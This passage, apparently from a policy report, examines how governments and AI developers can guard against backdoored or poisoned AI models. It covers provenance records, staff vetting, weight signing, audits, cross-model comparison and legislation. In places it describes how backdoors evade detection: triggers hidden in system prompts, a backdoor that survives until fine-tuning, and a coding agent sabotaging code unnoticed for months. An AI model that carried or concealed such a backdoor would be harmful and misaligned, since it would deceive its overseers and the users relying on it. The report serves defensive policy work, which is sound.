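An attacker might tamper with the filter instead. Developers can check for this by inserting known malicious samples and seeing whether the filter catches them. They can also divide the filter among several teams, so that few employees know enough to get around all of it. This division slows the work and makes the few people who understand the whole system more valuable to a spy.

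Provenance records help when a source turns out to be poisoned, but they don't show that the text was clean in the first place. For web text, a developer can record the address and time of collection, and for AI-written text, which model wrote it. The developer can then find every model trained on a poisoned source. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the New Zealand edition of a guide by eight allied cyber agencies, makes the same point about cryptographic fingerprints, which show only that data match what the publisher released.

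### Vetting staff and protecting the training systems

Filtering web text does not stop an employee from adding data after the filter has run. Background checks may identify some people with ties to a foreign service, but not anyone it recruits later. Companies can therefore require two people to approve any change to a dataset. If 1% of staff worked for a rival and the company paired approvers at random, only about one pair in 10,000 would consist of two spies. However, a competent service would try to influence the pairing, and a chief executive might order an exception. Background checks also don't apply to the AI agents that now write much of a laboratory's code, so the approval rule has to cover their changes too.

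A developer can protect the machines by storing data in a form nobody can alter, keeping copies in different places, and using logs that staff cannot edit. Banerjee and Aarne want the US standards institute NIST to write voluntary standards at three levels, based on RAND's framework for preventing theft.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of their operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminal groups, terrorists, disgruntled employees | About 10 people and up to $1 million |
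| 2 | Standard operations by foreign intelligence agencies | About 100 people for a year and up to $10 million |
| 3 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for several years and up to $1 billion |

A state that believes it has a decisive lead should expect the third kind of operation. Banerjee and Aarne say that defending against it still involves unsolved research problems, so a company can't simply buy protection. They also acknowledge that many of the available defenses slow developers down, which makes companies reluctant to adopt them. A perfectly secure training system will still learn from poisoned web pages if its owner includes them in the training data.

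### Signing the weights and recording the training

After pretraining and each later phase, a developer can save and sign the weights, along with a record of the data, settings and test results. Before release, someone independent can confirm that the model on the servers matches the approved version. This requires few resources and makes it hard to swap the weights between stages without anyone noticing. The check should include the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every request, because an attacker could put a trigger there.

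A signature does not show what happened within a stage. Signed versions might help investigators work out when a backdoor entered, but the first version that misbehaves may not be the one somebody tampered with. For example, Hu and colleagues' backdoor entered during pretraining but rarely worked until clean fine-tuning taught the model to hold a conversation.

A much fuller record would let an outsider repeat the training and compare the results. Banerjee and Aarne suggest storing the weights before and after every training step, together with the data, settings and random numbers used. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving one copy per step over 100,000 steps would require 200,000 terabytes. A developer could save fewer copies, but the auditor would then have to redo more of the training, which is expensive.

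Repeating the same training doesn't normally produce exactly the same weights, so an auditor may be unable to tell tampering from ordinary variation. If researchers solve that problem, a successful repeat would show that the developer trained the model as it claimed, but not that the model is free of backdoors, because any poisoned documents in the training data would produce the same backdoor again.

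Most organisations are far from having records like these. Plexal and Oxford's GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) draws on a small survey of 18 people from 13 organisations, in fields including finance, technology and defence. Of the 18, 14 said their organisation had only a limited or partial view of its AI supply chain. Plexal, the GCSCC and the allied agencies all recommend an AI bill of materials, a list of the components and data sources behind a system. A ministry with such lists could quickly find which of its systems used a compromised library, but the lists would not reveal a poisoned document inside an approved dataset.

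### Audits with access to the weights

An outside auditor who has the weights and the training data can run tests that an ordinary customer can't. The auditor may also be more willing than the company's staff to report tampering that an executive ordered. Banerjee and Aarne recommend testing every saved version, not just the finished model. A backdoor designed to evade the known tests could still pass.

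Auditing a very large model takes a lot of computing power. It also gives more people access to the model itself, which is the developer's most valuable file, so the auditor's staff and machines need the same protection as the developer's. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason not to upset it. A ministry can reduce that problem by writing audit rights into the contract, as the allied agencies suggest, and by choosing the auditor itself.

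### Using models to check one another

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the US government buy AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that employees use each company's models to check the others' work. The basic idea is sound, because if a trigger activates a backdoor in one model and the others don't contain it, that model's answers should differ from theirs. But Banerjee and Aarne go too far when they say this "ensures" that the other companies' models are trustworthy if one company is compromised.

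When two models disagree, somebody has to work out which answer is wrong. Uncompromised models also disagree, and if two of them differed on 5% of 10,000 questions a day, staff would have 500 disagreements to resolve each day. The allied agencies recommend comparing models trained on different data, but accept that the cost may be impractical for less risky work.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a stricter version for chips that would enforce international agreements on AI. Two rival blocs would each design and make a security processor to the same specification, and the device would lock unless every output matched. A backdoor in one processor could change the result only if the other processor made the same change, so even a third country could trust the device if it believed the blocs weren't conspiring.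 Both blocs would still have to trust the casing around the part that compares the outputs, so Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's casing inside the other's. They think buyers might accept it if the cost of security rose from, for example, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

Shutting down when two outputs disagree works for a security processor because each input has one correct output. Two models can reach different but reasonable intelligence assessments from the same evidence, so a ministry cannot shut down its AI whenever they disagree.

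Comparing models' answers fails when the models share the compromised component, because they could all give the same wrong answer. Three companies that collect the same web archive may all train on the same poisoned pages. Two models built on the same open-weight model may both inherit its backdoor, and a developer that trains on another model's output can import some of that model's traits. Comparison can also miss a compromise in shared software or chips, since a library that steals passwords need not change any model's answers.

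A ministry should ask what the suppliers' models have in common before paying for several. Complete separation is probably impossible for leading models, because their developers use much of the same public text and a few companies make most of the chips. Partial separation still helps against an attacker who has recruited someone at only one company.

### Keeping the ability to work without AI

If a state has to switch off a compromised system, its staff need another way to do the work. The allied agencies advise organisations to put continuity requirements in suppliers' contracts and to keep a plan for responding to incidents in the AI supply chain. They don't specifically tell governments to practise working without AI, but a plan is of little use if nobody has tried it.

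This kind of backup requires money and staff. A command that lost the Maven targeting system would probably have to strike fewer targets or check each one less carefully, unless it had kept many more trained analysts than it normally needed. An agency that has cut staff because of AI may have nobody left to take over.

Backup procedures also can't undo what a compromised system has already done. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent with a backdoor that goes undetected for nine months. Companies and agencies then have to rewrite years of software because they can't tell which code is safe. A record of which programs the agent wrote would at least narrow the search for unsafe code.

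Monitoring a deployed model and limiting what it can do may catch or contain some of the harm that earlier checks miss.

### What governments have done

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) published a revised guide to AI supply-chain risk in March with seven partners, including the US National Security Agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The guide lists "backdoor poisoning" as a risk. The revision also added advice to quarantine and test outside data, according to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026). The guide is advisory, so each organisation decides which measures to adopt.

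Some of that advice is too optimistic. The agencies recommend performance tests to reveal poisoning, although such tests usually miss backdoors. They also recommend adversarial training to make models more resistant to poisoned data, without mentioning that it can make an existing backdoor harder to find. The guide states that "adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data", but gives no example.

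American law has begun to impose duties on the Pentagon and its suppliers. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act that became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to adopt a security policy for its AI within 180 days. The policy must cover model tampering and supply-chain attacks, and set standards for testing and auditing. Congress also asked for a report by 31 August 2026, including the risks of models from "foreign countries of concern".

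*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for contractors that covers insiders, counterfeit parts, data poisoning and tampering, and that protects model weights as well as ordinary software. *CMMC for AI?*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the framework will become part of defence contract rules and the programme that certifies contractors' security. Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh these protections against how much they would slow AI down, which gives officials a reason to weaken the ones that slow it most.

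Neither section uses the word "backdoor", but tampering and data poisoning are broad enough to include one. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) also directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by rival states. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires a Pentagon team to assess the department's major AI systems by 2028. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that the Pentagon may emphasize safety less in those assessments than the law's wording suggests.

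The White House has relied on voluntary promises from AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). In December they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

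These audits may not look for implants. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the auditors will "monitor model safety". The planned controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor could interpret that job to include searching for backdoors, but the quoted commitments don't require a search or promise access to the weights. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government also reviews some models before release, under a framework it has kept private. Outsiders therefore can't check whether that review covers implants.

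Britain funds research through its Laboratory for AI Security Research, which supported the survey of 18 people. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to take appropriate measures against poisoned data and models, but it exempts systems used only for defence or national security. China requires developers of public AI services to use lawful data sources, and a 2024 technical standard calls for rejecting any source with more than 5% illegal or harmful content. That limit is meant for forbidden content, and a few hundred planted documents in a large source would fall far below it.

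### What specialists recommend

Besides the NIST standards, Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to pay teams of experts to attack AI companies. Intelligence staff would try to break into the training systems, and private specialists would try to poison the models. Their precedent is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools and exposed serious weaknesses in American networks. The testing would start with one or two volunteer companies and might become compulsory for large federal contractors in the third year.

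The exercise would be least informative about poisoned web data. Later training may remove the poison, and Banerjee and Aarne say they aren't sure how to test this. If an attack on a real training run succeeded, the company might have to start again at great expense. They therefore recommend attacking a copy of the training system, although this makes the test less realistic.

They also propose a centre where AI companies and intelligence agencies would share warnings. Companies would need legal protection to take part, because competition law might treat details of a poisoning attack as sensitive business information. Finally, they propose government research on finding subverted models, securing the machines used to train models, and getting useful work from models that nobody fully trusts.

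Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, surveyed more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Respondents ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first for importance, sharing information about incidents second, and methods for auditing AI companies and systems seventh. They rated a public collection of security tools and guidance the best value for money, followed by standards for realistic test attacks and plans for responding to incidents.

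None of the ten steps ranked most important deals specifically with finding implants, though better audits and shared warnings would help. The top-ranked step may do little against a careful saboteur, because a state can't punish a rival for an implant it hasn't found or can't attribute. The rankings are opinions, not measurements of how much each step would reduce the risk. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells audits and test attacks to AI laboratories. The paper discloses this connection, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether it had influenced the recommendations.

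### Should a state build everything at home?

Some officials in Washington and Beijing favour the simpler answer of relying less on foreign technology. The Crypto AG case supports their view, because a government that made its own cipher machines had no foreign supplier who could weaken them. A domestic supplier is also easier to inspect, and a rival state cannot legally order it to change an update.

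Foreign intelligence services can compromise domestic companies, as Russia's did when it altered the software of SolarWinds, an American company. They can also recruit insiders. A domestic model would learn from public web pages that anyone abroad can write. A state could train only on text produced at home, but it would have much less text and would still need to check that nobody had planted any of it.

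The drawbacks would be serious even for the United States, which relies on factories in Taiwan for most of its leading chips. A smaller country might have to choose between a weak domestic model and a much stronger foreign one. Plexal and Oxford's GCSCC list the splitting of AI into separate national systems as its own risk. If a country ended up with only one supplier, its ministries also could not compare models from different suppliers, and a rival would need to recruit insiders at only one company.

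A separate production line for government chips could help a saboteur by showing which chips are worth altering. Aarne and Petrie's proposal for jointly supervised chips would assign finished devices to customers at random, so that someone who compromised a batch could not steer it to a chosen buyer.

The case for domestic supply is strongest where a foreign company would have continuing control, for example by hosting a military model, retraining it or sending it updates. It is weaker for a component that a state can examine once and then keep unchanged, if the examination is good enough.
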